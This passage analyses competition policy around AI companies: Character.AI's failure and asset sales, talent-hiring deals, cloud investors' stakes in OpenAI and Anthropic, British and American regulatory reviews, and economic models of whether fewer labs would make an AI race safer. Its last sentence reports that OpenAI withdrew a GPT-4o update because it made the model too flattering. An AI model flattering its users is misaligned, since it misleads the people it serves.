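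Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for the app, brand and models. A judge had made Character.AI reveal that the investment firm Octave Advisors was behind the bidder (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Character.AI valued the bid at over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026), including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business...* (2026). Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale that included children's chats, and Character.AI says it won't transfer the accounts of users under 18. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December. Together, the sales would raise about $52 million, roughly 2% of what Google paid.

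### Why Character.AI failed

In *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, Siegler (2026) blames Google for taking the founders and several of the best staff, but concedes that some of the company's problems came before the deal. The most serious was the death of a 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with the app's characters. His mother sued that October. The founders were still running the company when he died, so their departure can't explain her lawsuit. Other families also sued, filing three suits in one week of September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle several cases without admitting liability.

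Character.AI's new chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed its bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The operational problems alone were enough to bankrupt the company. From January to August 2026, it spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays 404 Media's reading of the court papers. That is about $9.5 million a month, compared with revenue of $5.3 million in its best month. Even without legal costs, Character.AI would have lost around $4 million a month. Insurers also reimbursed some of its settlement costs.

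Other AI companies lose far more money than Character.AI and survive because investors keep funding them. According to Rijo, lawsuits and regulators frightened investors away from Character.AI. The loss of its founders and its own models probably did too. Nobody has measured how much each factor mattered.

But the company was in a weak position before Google made its offer. Its computing bill averaged $13.8 million a month in 2024, about 23 times its subscription revenue that January. At that rate, the $150 million it had raised in 2023 would have lasted about eleven months. With Shazeer in charge it could probably have raised more, and it had reportedly discussed partnerships with Meta and xAI, so the realistic alternative to the Google deal was another rich backer. High costs look like the main reason Character.AI failed, and losing the founders probably removed its best chance of finding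 someone to cover those costs.

### Adept, Scale AI and Windsurf

Adept was developing AI agents that operate office software. When it announced the Amazon deal, it said that continuing to build its own models would have required devoting much of its attention to raising money. It planned to keep selling businesses agents built on its existing technology. Amazon released a similar agent, Nova Act, nine months later, so the people who moved seem to have continued much the same work.

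Scale AI supplied the labelled examples that developers use to train models. It did not compete with Meta's models, but its customers included Meta's competitors. Google, its largest customer, and many others stopped working with Scale because they now saw it as part of Meta. Within weeks Scale cut 200 employees and ended work with 500 contractors. Scale and its workers suffered most of the damage, because customers could switch to other data suppliers, such as Surge AI.

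Windsurf made a popular AI tool for programmers. OpenAI had planned to buy the company for about $3 billion, but the talks collapsed, and Google hired its leaders instead. Three days later, Cognition, which makes a coding agent called Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. Google released its own coding tool, Antigravity, that November. Programmers could still use Windsurf and had a new alternative to it, a much better result than an authority might have feared when the founders left.

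### Who got the money

Most of the money in these deals went to investors and to the people who left. Character.AI's investors were reportedly paid at a valuation of $2.5 billion, two and a half times the company's 2023 valuation. Adept's investors got back roughly what they had put in. Windsurf's investors reportedly received about half of the $2.4 billion Google paid, and the other half went into pay packages for the roughly 40 people Google hired.

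Some recent recruits at Windsurf stood to get nothing from the Google deal until Cognition bought the company and gave every remaining employee a financial share in the deal. Three weeks later, Cognition laid off 30 of them and offered the rest money to leave. Scale distributed Meta's money to its shareholders, including staff with vested shares, and let them keep their stakes, but this did little for employees who had just joined.

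Hiring deals may encourage more people to start or fund companies, because founders and investors can be more confident of a good payout. But an ordinary engineer who accepts a low salary in return for shares takes a bigger risk if the founders can leave and the buyer doesn't have to buy the shares.

### Hiring people to keep them from a rival

*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) shows that a large company can profit from taking on a team it has little use for, if that keeps the team away from a competitor. The paper calls this talent hoarding. Its model has two large companies that compete with each other and a start-up in an unrelated market, so neither company would buy it to remove a rival. The first company discovers the start-up before the second does. Each can tell whether the team would suit its own work, but not whether it would suit the other's.

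Suppose each large company earns $1,000 million a year and the start-up earns $100 million, which is also the price of taking it over. The profits after a deal depend on how well the team suits the buyer:

| | Buyer's profit before paying | Other large company's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | $1,000 million | $1,000 million |
| Team suits the buyer | $1,250 million | $850 million |
| Team doesn't suit the buyer | $1,040 million | $980 million |

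If the team suits the first company, it adds $250 million there, compared with $100 million at the start-up, so the deal puts people to better use. If it doesn't, the team adds just $40 million and the first company loses $60 million on the deal. The first company may go ahead anyway, because if it declines, the team might suit the second company, and the first would then lose $150 million in profit. When the chance of that is at least 40%, declining has an expected loss of at least $60 million, so a wasteful hire is no worse for the first company than doing nothing.

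Customers also gain or lose. Suppose the start-up's product is worth $60 million more to its users than they pay for it, and disappears in any deal. The large companies' customers gain $90 million if the team suits its new employer and $20 million if it doesn't. Customers as a whole are then $30 million better off after a good match and $40 million worse off after a bad one.

| Chance that the team suits a given company | Who hires the team | Average effect on customers of allowing hires |
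|---|---|---|
| 30% | Only a company it suits | Gain of $15 million |
| 50% | The first company, suited or not | Loss of $5 million |
| 70% | The first company, suited or not | Gain of $9 million |

In this example, a ban would help customers only if the chance is between 40% and about 57%, because below that range nobody hoards and above it most hires are good matches. An authority is unlikely to know the chance that precisely. Benkert and colleagues accept this and leave open whether stricter control would do more good than harm.

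Timing matters as much as the odds. If both companies know about the start-up and bid at once, the one that suits the team wins, because it would pay up to $270 million to keep the team from the other, which would pay only $190 million. Hoarding is also less likely where there are many competitors, and more likely where a dominant company faces a challenger. The basic model best describes tiny, little-known start-ups, and Shazeer was well known in the industry, so the model gives little reason to think that Google hired him without having a use for him. It does show that an authority can't treat a hire as harmless just because the two companies sell different things.

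The model assumes that the start-up already exists, but it also bears on the incentive to found one. In its basic form, founders receive only what the company was worth on its own, so the prospect of a deal gives them no extra reason to start one. If they can bargain for part of the gain from a good match, they have more reason to found companies. They will also demand more from the first bidder, because a better offer may follow. With the figures above, hoarding becomes unprofitable once founders can expect more than 60% of the gain from a good match. Rules that help start-ups attract several bidders could therefore both encourage new companies and reduce hoarding.

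Benkert and colleagues find that a company may buy a minority stake in a start-up instead of hoarding its team, if being an investor lets it block a rival from hiring them. Each such deal wastes less talent because the start-up keeps working, but companies make more of them.

### How long hired teams stay

Talent hoarding works only while the people stay. The management scholar J. Daniel Kim used American census records to compare employees of acquired technology start-ups with similar people the buyers had hired in the ordinary way. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires.

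The acquired workers in Kim's study had not chosen their new employer, which may be why so many left. The staff who moved to Google, Amazon and Meta accepted individual offers, often with large payments for staying, so they may stay longer. But Shazeer left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal that brought him back (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)). He had been one of Gemini's leaders, so a direct competitor eventually gained from Google's hire.

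Benkert and colleagues cite further evidence that acquired employees leave sooner than others, and that many of those who leave join another start-up. If that holds for AI researchers, some of the competition that a hiring deal removes will return within a few years at a different company. An authority can't count on this, because large pay packages may keep the most valuable people from leaving during the years when that competition matters.

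### Rescue of a failing company or removal of a rival?

An official examining Character.AI in August 2024 could have found that it was spending far more than it earned. The company had also announced that it would rely more on other developers' models, so the official would not have had to predict the loss of an independent model developer. The bankruptcy was a reasonable guess. The official could hardly have predicted the lawsuits, since none had reached a court, or Shazeer's eventual move to OpenAI.

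Scale's troubles were easier to foresee. One day after Scale's chief executive confirmed his move to Meta, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop using Scale. An authority could therefore have learned the deal's most important consequence by asking Google.

American merger law already recognises rescues through the failing-firm defence. The companies must show that the target will soon be unable to pay its debts, that it couldn't recover through bankruptcy, and that it looked in good faith for a buyer who would do less harm to competition. An authority could ask nearly the same questions about a hiring deal. It would need records of the start-up's cash balance, monthly losses, recent attempts to raise money, and offers from other companies, including offers for the staff. The buyer's internal documents would show whether the buyer had work for the team or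 mainly wanted to keep other companies from hiring them.

Windsurf would fail such a test, because Cognition was willing to buy the business even after its leaders had left. Scale was not failing either, but Meta was buying a supplier, so the deal threatened rivals' access to that supplier rather than the number of model developers. Adept's deal was closer to a rescue, judging by the company's own account of how hard it was to raise money, but Adept, like Poolside, had reason to stress its difficulties.

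In 2024, Character.AI would have met the first condition only if investors had refused it more money, and it probably would not have met the last, because Meta and xAI were reportedly interested. Missing a condition doesn't make the deal harmful, since the alternative, as with DeepMind, may have been another large buyer. Disney's 2026 deal looks much more like a rescue, because Character.AI was close to running out of money and Disney had no comparable chatbot. But even a deal that rescues the staff can make the company harder to save. Disney hired most of Character.AI's employees before the auction, which left 18 for any buyer who wanted to run the app.

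## Investments by Microsoft, Amazon and Google in OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic kept their teams and sold minority stakes to large cloud companies. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and another $10 billion in January 2023. Amazon and Google invested in Anthropic. By January 2025 the three investors had put in more than $20 billion, according to the FTC, and all three were developing their own AI models.

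A minority stake can weaken competition even though it doesn't reduce the number of competitors. An investor with a share of a rival's profits loses less when customers leave for that rival. It may also get a say in the rival's decisions or see its confidential plans. If the investor also supplies the rival's computing power, it can slow the rival down by supplying less.

### What a 27% stake does to the investor's incentives

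Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI, and both companies sell AI assistants to businesses. Suppose Microsoft raises the price of its assistant slightly and loses $100 of sales. If 30% of those sales go to OpenAI (economists call this share the diversion ratio), OpenAI gains $30 of sales. If half of that is profit, OpenAI earns an extra $15, and Microsoft's 27% share is worth $4.05. If Microsoft owned all of OpenAI, it would get back the full $15.

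Suppose Microsoft also keeps half of each sale as profit. Losing a dollar of sales would cost it 50 cents without the stake, 46 cents with it, and 35 cents with full ownership. In a simple textbook model where demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, Microsoft would raise its price by about 2% with the stake and 7.5% with full ownership, before OpenAI reacted. A full owner would also have a reason to raise OpenAI's prices, because some of the customers OpenAI lost would go to Microsoft. A passive stake gives OpenAI no such reason, since OpenAI owns none of Microsoft.

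The 30% and the 50% are invented. The calculation also assumes equal prices, so that customers who switch spend as much at OpenAI as they did at Microsoft. If OpenAI charged half as much, Microsoft would get back only 2 cents. Finally, the calculation assumes that Microsoft receives its full share of any profit, but an earlier agreement reportedly capped Microsoft's profit at $92 billion, according to the FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

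The calculation also leaves out what Microsoft earns as OpenAI's supplier. If OpenAI spent 40 cents of each dollar of sales on Microsoft's computing power, and Microsoft kept a quarter of that as profit, Microsoft would get back another 3 cents, for a total of about 7 cents.

Voting rights can change the result much more. Suppose Microsoft still had 27% of the profits but could also set OpenAI's prices, and raised them until OpenAI lost $100 of sales. OpenAI would lose $50 of profit, of which Microsoft would bear $13.50. If 30% of those sales went to Microsoft, it would gain $15 of profit, leaving it $1.50 better off. A full owner would gain the same $15 but bear the whole $50 loss.

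An investor that controls a rival but owns only a small part of it can therefore have more reason to hold the rival back than a full owner would. The other shareholders would lose $36.50 in this example, so they would have good reason to object. Their power to stop it depends on votes, board seats and vetoes, so an authority can't judge a stake by its percentage alone.

### The British inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI

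Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in British law. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide a company's policy in practice, and the highest is a controlling legal interest. An investor that moves up a level can trigger a new merger review.

As in the Inflection case, the CMA believed Microsoft had gained material influence, in this case over OpenAI in 2019. Microsoft accepted this during the inquiry, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The CMA chose not to investigate the 2019 investment because AI was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI wasn't selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft briefed the CMA on its new agreement with OpenAI, but the CMA decided that Microsoft's level of influence had not changed. By the end of that year it was too late to review the original investment, because the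 CMA normally has only four months after a deal closes or becomes public. The CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

Events in November 2023 suggested that it might have. On 17 November the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Two days later Microsoft said it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. A large majority of OpenAI's staff then threatened to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. On 21 November Microsoft confirmed that it would hire any who wanted to join, and that evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return and most of the board would be replaced. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the result would have been a far larger version of Microsoft's later deal with Inflection.

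The CMA began investigating on 8 December. It concluded that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The board's reasons for dismissing Altman were unrelated to Microsoft, and Altman, other executives and the staff had all put pressure on the board. But the CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support. Microsoft had no vote or seat on the nonprofit's board, so its influence that week came mainly from its ability to offer jobs to the entire staff.

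Supplying computing power gave Microsoft more lasting influence. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier for years while OpenAI's needs grew rapidly. The CMA found that this let Microsoft put significant pressure on OpenAI and had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. In September 2024 it gave a different account of Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, but the CMA removed the details from the published text.

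Microsoft also had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could still use and sell that technology. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. But Microsoft accepted OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT features on Apple devices. OpenAI also launched ChatGPT Enterprise, which Microsoft said was aimed directly at Microsoft's business customers, and raised money from other investors in October 2024.

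In January 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive supply agreement. Microsoft kept a right of first refusal over new computing capacity, but OpenAI could now build more of it with other companies. This allowed OpenAI to start Stargate, a plan to invest an initial $100 billion in American data centres. Microsoft remained the only supplier of computing for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their products.

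On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control, and that it therefore had no power to review the partnership. It said the decision did not mean that the partnership raised no competition concerns. The investigation had taken about 15 months, although the formal merger inquiry lasted only a day. *Open and shut?*, an analysis by the law firm Macfarlanes, suggests that the companies may have changed some terms in response to the investigation. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want the changes, because its leaders reportedly thought Microsoft was too slow to supply servers.

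Critics suspected that government pressure to promote economic growth had influenced the decision, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The published evidence is enough to support the CMA's conclusion, since a company under Microsoft's control would hardly have been free to pursue Microsoft's customers and find other suppliers. But the CMA relied particularly on the January 2025 changes, so the case for de facto control would have been stronger a year earlier.

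The decision not to investigate in 2019 mattered more. At the time, the CMA had the power to review Microsoft's influence but little reason to think OpenAI would become important. Once OpenAI was important, the CMA could act only if Microsoft gained more control. An investor that gains influence over a lab before the lab has products can therefore keep that influence without a review, even if the lab becomes one of the most important in the industry.

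### Why the CMA did not take up the Anthropic investments

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic between September 2023 and March 2024 through notes that could convert into non-voting shares, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon became Anthropic's primary cloud provider for some work and gained the right to consult with Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association, argued that Amazon had no material influence because it had only a minority stake and no exclusive rights.

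The CMA never decided whether that was correct, because the deal failed the size tests. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the CMA found no product for which the two companies together accounted for 25% of UK supply. The much smaller Inflection deal had passed the 25% test only because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI let the CMA count ChatGPT's share as Microsoft's. Amazon had no such influence over the maker of a popular chatbot.

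Google's investment fell outside the CMA's merger jurisdiction for a different reason. Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, had no right to appoint directors, and supplied computing power without an exclusive contract. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concluded that this did not give Google material influence over Anthropic. Google also had consultation rights, but other investors had the same or similar ones. The CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while examining Amazon's investment, although Google and Anthropic had signed the first version of their agreement in October 2022.

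The CMA therefore never assessed how either investment affected competition. The UK's newer test, which covers companies whose products don't overlap, might apply to an investment like Amazon's if the investor had a large enough share of some UK market. But the CMA would still have to show that the investor had at least material influence over the company, and non-voting shares make that harder.

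### What the FTC's staff found in the contracts

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The published version of the January 2025 staff report often doesn't identify which company a document came from, which makes it less useful.

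The FTC staff found that the investors had received substantial equity and rights to a share of revenue, and that some had consultation rights or exclusive rights. One lab couldn't release a new model itself before offering it on its investor's cloud, or attract customers by selling a better version directly.

The labs had also promised to spend much of the investors' money on the investors' own cloud services. Anthropic reportedly agreed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years and at least $3 billion with Google. The staff called this circular spending. For example, if a cloud company invests $4 billion, gets all of it back in orders and spends $2.4 billion to fill them, its stake costs it $2.4 billion, while an ordinary investor would pay the full $4 billion. The advantage is smaller when computing power is scarce, because the cloud company could have sold the same capacity to someone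 else.

One investor saw little risk in the arrangement. It noted internally that if the lab ran out of money, it could use the extra computing capacity itself or sell it to others.

The contracts also gave investors information that competitors would normally keep secret. One investor could see its partner's weekly revenue trends, and one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. An internal document described a partnership as a "bridge" until the investor's own model was competitive. In a 2023 interview cited by the staff, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

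Sharing knowledge this way could make the investor a stronger competitor, which would help customers. But a lab has less reason to pay for expensive research if its investor can soon copy the results.

At another meeting, an investor's executives agreed that it made little sense to spend money both on a partner and on developing the same kind of AI themselves. This resembles a reverse killer acquisition. If the investor would otherwise have built a good model, its investment may have left customers with one fewer supplier, even though the lab stayed independent.

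The staff identified three areas to watch: investors might limit other labs' access to computing power and skilled staff, they might use confidential information to compete with their partners, and the contracts might make it harder for labs to change suppliers. Changes to OpenAI's public code suggested that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after agreeing to do so. The report didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law, and the staff said that measuring the effect on competition would require evidence from other companies.

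The FTC published the study three days before a new president took office. The law firm article *Cloud and Competition Policy* (Troutman, 2025) said the study's significance under the new administration was uncertain. The FTC's two main concerns about investors were their access to information and their control over computing power. Both apply even to non-voting stakes, which the CMA found hardest to review.

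### Stakes and contracts by late 2026

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025. According to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026), the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft received 27%. Microsoft therefore has a slightly larger financial stake than the Foundation but much less formal power. OpenAI has since sold new shares, which may have reduced Microsoft's percentage, but this would change the earlier calculation only slightly. At 23%, Microsoft would get back about 3.5 cents per dollar of lost sales instead of 4.

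As part of the reorganisation, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over new computing capacity. In April 2026 the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive, and OpenAI became free to sell its products through any cloud provider.

Large investors now have stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other. The table lists reported investments and later announced ones, some of which depend on conditions and may not be paid in full.

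| Investor | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $13.75 billion by October 2024 | Up to $5 billion, announced November 2025 |
| Amazon | Up to $50 billion, announced February 2026 | $8 billion by November 2024; up to $25 billion more, announced April 2026 |
| Google | None announced | $2.55 billion by late 2024; up to $40 billion more, reported April 2026 |
| Nvidia | $30 billion, announced February 2026 | Up to $10 billion, announced November 2025 |

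Several of these investments came with cloud contracts. Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft in November 2025 and over $100 billion of Amazon's technology in April 2026. OpenAI had signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon before Amazon invested in it. Each lab can now use competition between suppliers to negotiate better terms, so it depends less on any one supplier than OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023. But an investor in both labs could learn the confidential plans of each, and it would gain less than an investor in only one lab from helping that lab take customers from the other.

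Nvidia supplies chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and the cloud companies that serve them. A chip maker with stakes in some labs might favour them over other labs when chips are scarce. But share deals between chip makers and labs can also help a weaker supplier compete. In October 2025 AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if OpenAI bought large numbers of AMD's chips and met other conditions. The deal gave OpenAI a reason to help a competitor of Nvidia grow.

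Microsoft now depends heavily on OpenAI as a customer. OpenAI brought it $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026 and owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that period, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). In the following quarter, revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at about 70%.

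These sales give Microsoft a strong reason to keep supplying OpenAI with computing power, because Microsoft would lose much of its own AI business if it cut OpenAI off. They also give it a reason to keep OpenAI from moving its work to other clouds. As a supplier, Microsoft would rather OpenAI grew, even if OpenAI took some customers from Microsoft's own assistant.

### Did the money shut rivals out or create them?

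An investor could foreclose competition by keeping a leading lab's models from competing clouds and software companies, or by denying computing power to labs it hasn't invested in. It could also commit a lab to spending its money on the investor's cloud, so that other clouds lose one of their largest potential customers.

There is some evidence for each. Before 2026 other companies could build on OpenAI's API only through Microsoft's cloud, which made it harder for competing clouds to attract customers who wanted those models. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed computing power for short periods. That might have been an ordinary shortage, but large commitments to partners would have left less capacity for other customers. OpenAI's exclusive contract with Microsoft also kept its spending away from other clouds for years.

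The best argument for the investments is that the labs could not have competed without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each and that this would rise to $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Amazon said its money was "helping to spur entry and competition" (The Independent, *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). Amazon had an interest in saying so, but Anthropic did become one of the leading labs and now competes with models made by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so Google helped fund a direct competitor to its own Gemini.

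The counterfactual is different for each investment. In 2019 OpenAI had no commercial product, and few investors would have given it $1 billion and a supercomputer. By January 2023, two months after the launch of ChatGPT, more investors would probably have been interested. By October 2024 OpenAI could raise large sums from investors that didn't sell cloud services, and that month it raised $6.6 billion from a group that included Thrive Capital and SoftBank. The claim that only a cloud company could have funded OpenAI is strongest for the 2019 investment, which the CMA decided not to investigate, and gets weaker with each later one.

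The labs may have needed the money but not every condition attached to it. Anthropic raised billions from Amazon and Google while selling its models through both companies' clouds, which suggests that large investors did not always require exclusive rights. OpenAI may have had less bargaining power in 2019, when its prospects were much less certain. But Microsoft gave up most of its exclusive rights in 2025 and 2026 and still kept its stake in OpenAI, which remained a very large customer.

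An authority could therefore have allowed the investments and objected to particular terms, such as exclusive supply, a ban on releasing models elsewhere first, or the use of a lab's confidential data to build competing models. It would not have had to predict whether OpenAI or Anthropic would succeed, because those terms could limit competition either way. Once the CMA found that it had no power to review the deals, it could not use merger law to restrict such terms. Ordinary competition law covers agreements between independent companies, but an authority would have to show that a particular term harmed competition.

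## Whether fewer AI companies would mean safer AI

Competition authorities judge deals by how they affect the price and quality of what customers buy. Some researchers worry that competing labs may skimp on safety because they fear a rival will finish first. If they are right, a merger that is bad for customers could still make a disaster less likely.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known version of this argument is a mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In it, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk of disaster depends only on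 the winner's safety level.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. The team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. When µ is high, ability mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety.

Suppose two teams compete, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its level to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning is worth 0.8 to it and losing is worth nothing, so it gains 0.008. In the half of cases it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, so it loses 0.005. The team comes out ahead, and the other team reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and loss from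 a further cut of 0.01 are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

In general, teams that know nobody's capability choose a safety level of µ/(e × n), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Hostility and the number of teams multiply each other, so halving the hostility reduces the danger as much as halving the number of teams. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

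| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Three teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own | 67% | 75% | 56% | 63% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 75% | 42% | 53% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows where it stands can adjust how much risk it takes. Weak teams cut safety to have a chance when they know only their own capability. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, because at any higher level the runner-up could win by taking fewer precautions.

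More teams usually mean more danger, but when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. When µ is 6 and e is 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

### What a merger would change in the model

Armstrong and colleagues say the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage groups to merge. In the table, going from three teams to two lowers the danger by 7 to 33 percentage points. But in the model, the merged team's capability is random, like any other team's, while a real authority would know which labs were merging.

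Suppose everyone knows that three labs have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and e is 1. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If the top two merge and keep the better capability, the lead grows to 0.5 and the chance falls to 50%. If the bottom two merge and keep the better capability, the chance stays at 80%. If combining their staff instead raises their capability to 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%.

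In this example, a merger between the two strongest competitors helps safety, but it is also the merger that a competition authority has most reason to block. A merger of two weaker labs makes the race more dangerous, even though it might help customers by creating a stronger challenger.

A merger doesn't make the remaining labs less hostile to each other, and it may not even end the rivalry inside the merged company. Google, for example, kept DeepMind and Google Brain separate for nine years. New ownership doesn't guarantee caution either, as the lapse of DeepMind's safety board showed. The model also leaves out prices, the benefits of getting AI sooner, and any harm from one company having so much power.

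### Later models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry shifts resources towards speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt them even if they dropped out. Consolidation can therefore help in some settings. Below the critical number, extra resources reduce the danger because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). In this model, a cap on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few labs.

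In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares the effects of having fewer labs with those of a rule that binds every lab. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Moving slowly leaves more time for safety research, but a lab that is alone in moving slowly may lose a commercial prize.

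| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% is an assumption from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the other figures depend on it. If three racing labs faced a 25% risk instead, a common rule would reduce it to about 4%. The rows are still useful to compare, because a merger that leaves two labs reduces the risk less than an agreement among three to take one extra year. A single lab would go as slowly as labs under the common rule because it would have no rivals, but its customers would have no other supplier.

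Gan also finds that if one lab slows down alone, it does little to reduce the risk. When one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

Other models suggest that rivals might restrain themselves. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find in *Racing to Ruin* that two competing firms push a dangerous technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But there is a limit to how far they will go if each sees immediately when the other stops. If they learn of it only after a long delay, they may race until disaster is certain. In their *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms race when the danger is low and may either race or hold back when it is moderate. When it is high, holding back is an equilibrium but constant racing is not. Restraint is harder to sustain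 if firms can hide their most capable models.

This qualifies the 2013 finding that knowing about rivals' progress is dangerous. In the 2013 model, teams choose their precautions once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to take risks. When firms can respond to each other over time, a firm is more willing to slow down if it can check that its rival has done the same.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much gloomier conclusion. In its model, a disaster would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so the prospect of one doesn't affect either side's decision about whether to move first, and both race however large the disaster would be. The disagreement seems to depend on what a lab expects its rival to do after it stops. If the rival would carry on regardless, stopping gives up the prize without preventing the disaster.

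A merger could also affect the labs outside it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind leads to less safe development. A merger of the top two labs might therefore give them room to be careful while making the others more reckless. This effect doesn't appear in the 2013 model when everyone's capability is known, because a distant rival can't win.

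### Reasons to want several labs

A business won't pay much for an AI agent that deletes its files or leaks its data, so safety can help a lab compete, though the race models mostly assume that it only slows a lab down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that, for many types of accident, fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety. This is most convincing for accidents that hurt the customer, because customers have much less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder to use in an attack on somebody else.

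Customers can also want something unsafe. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmth, yet OpenAI had withdrawn an April 2025 update to that model because it made the model too flattering.

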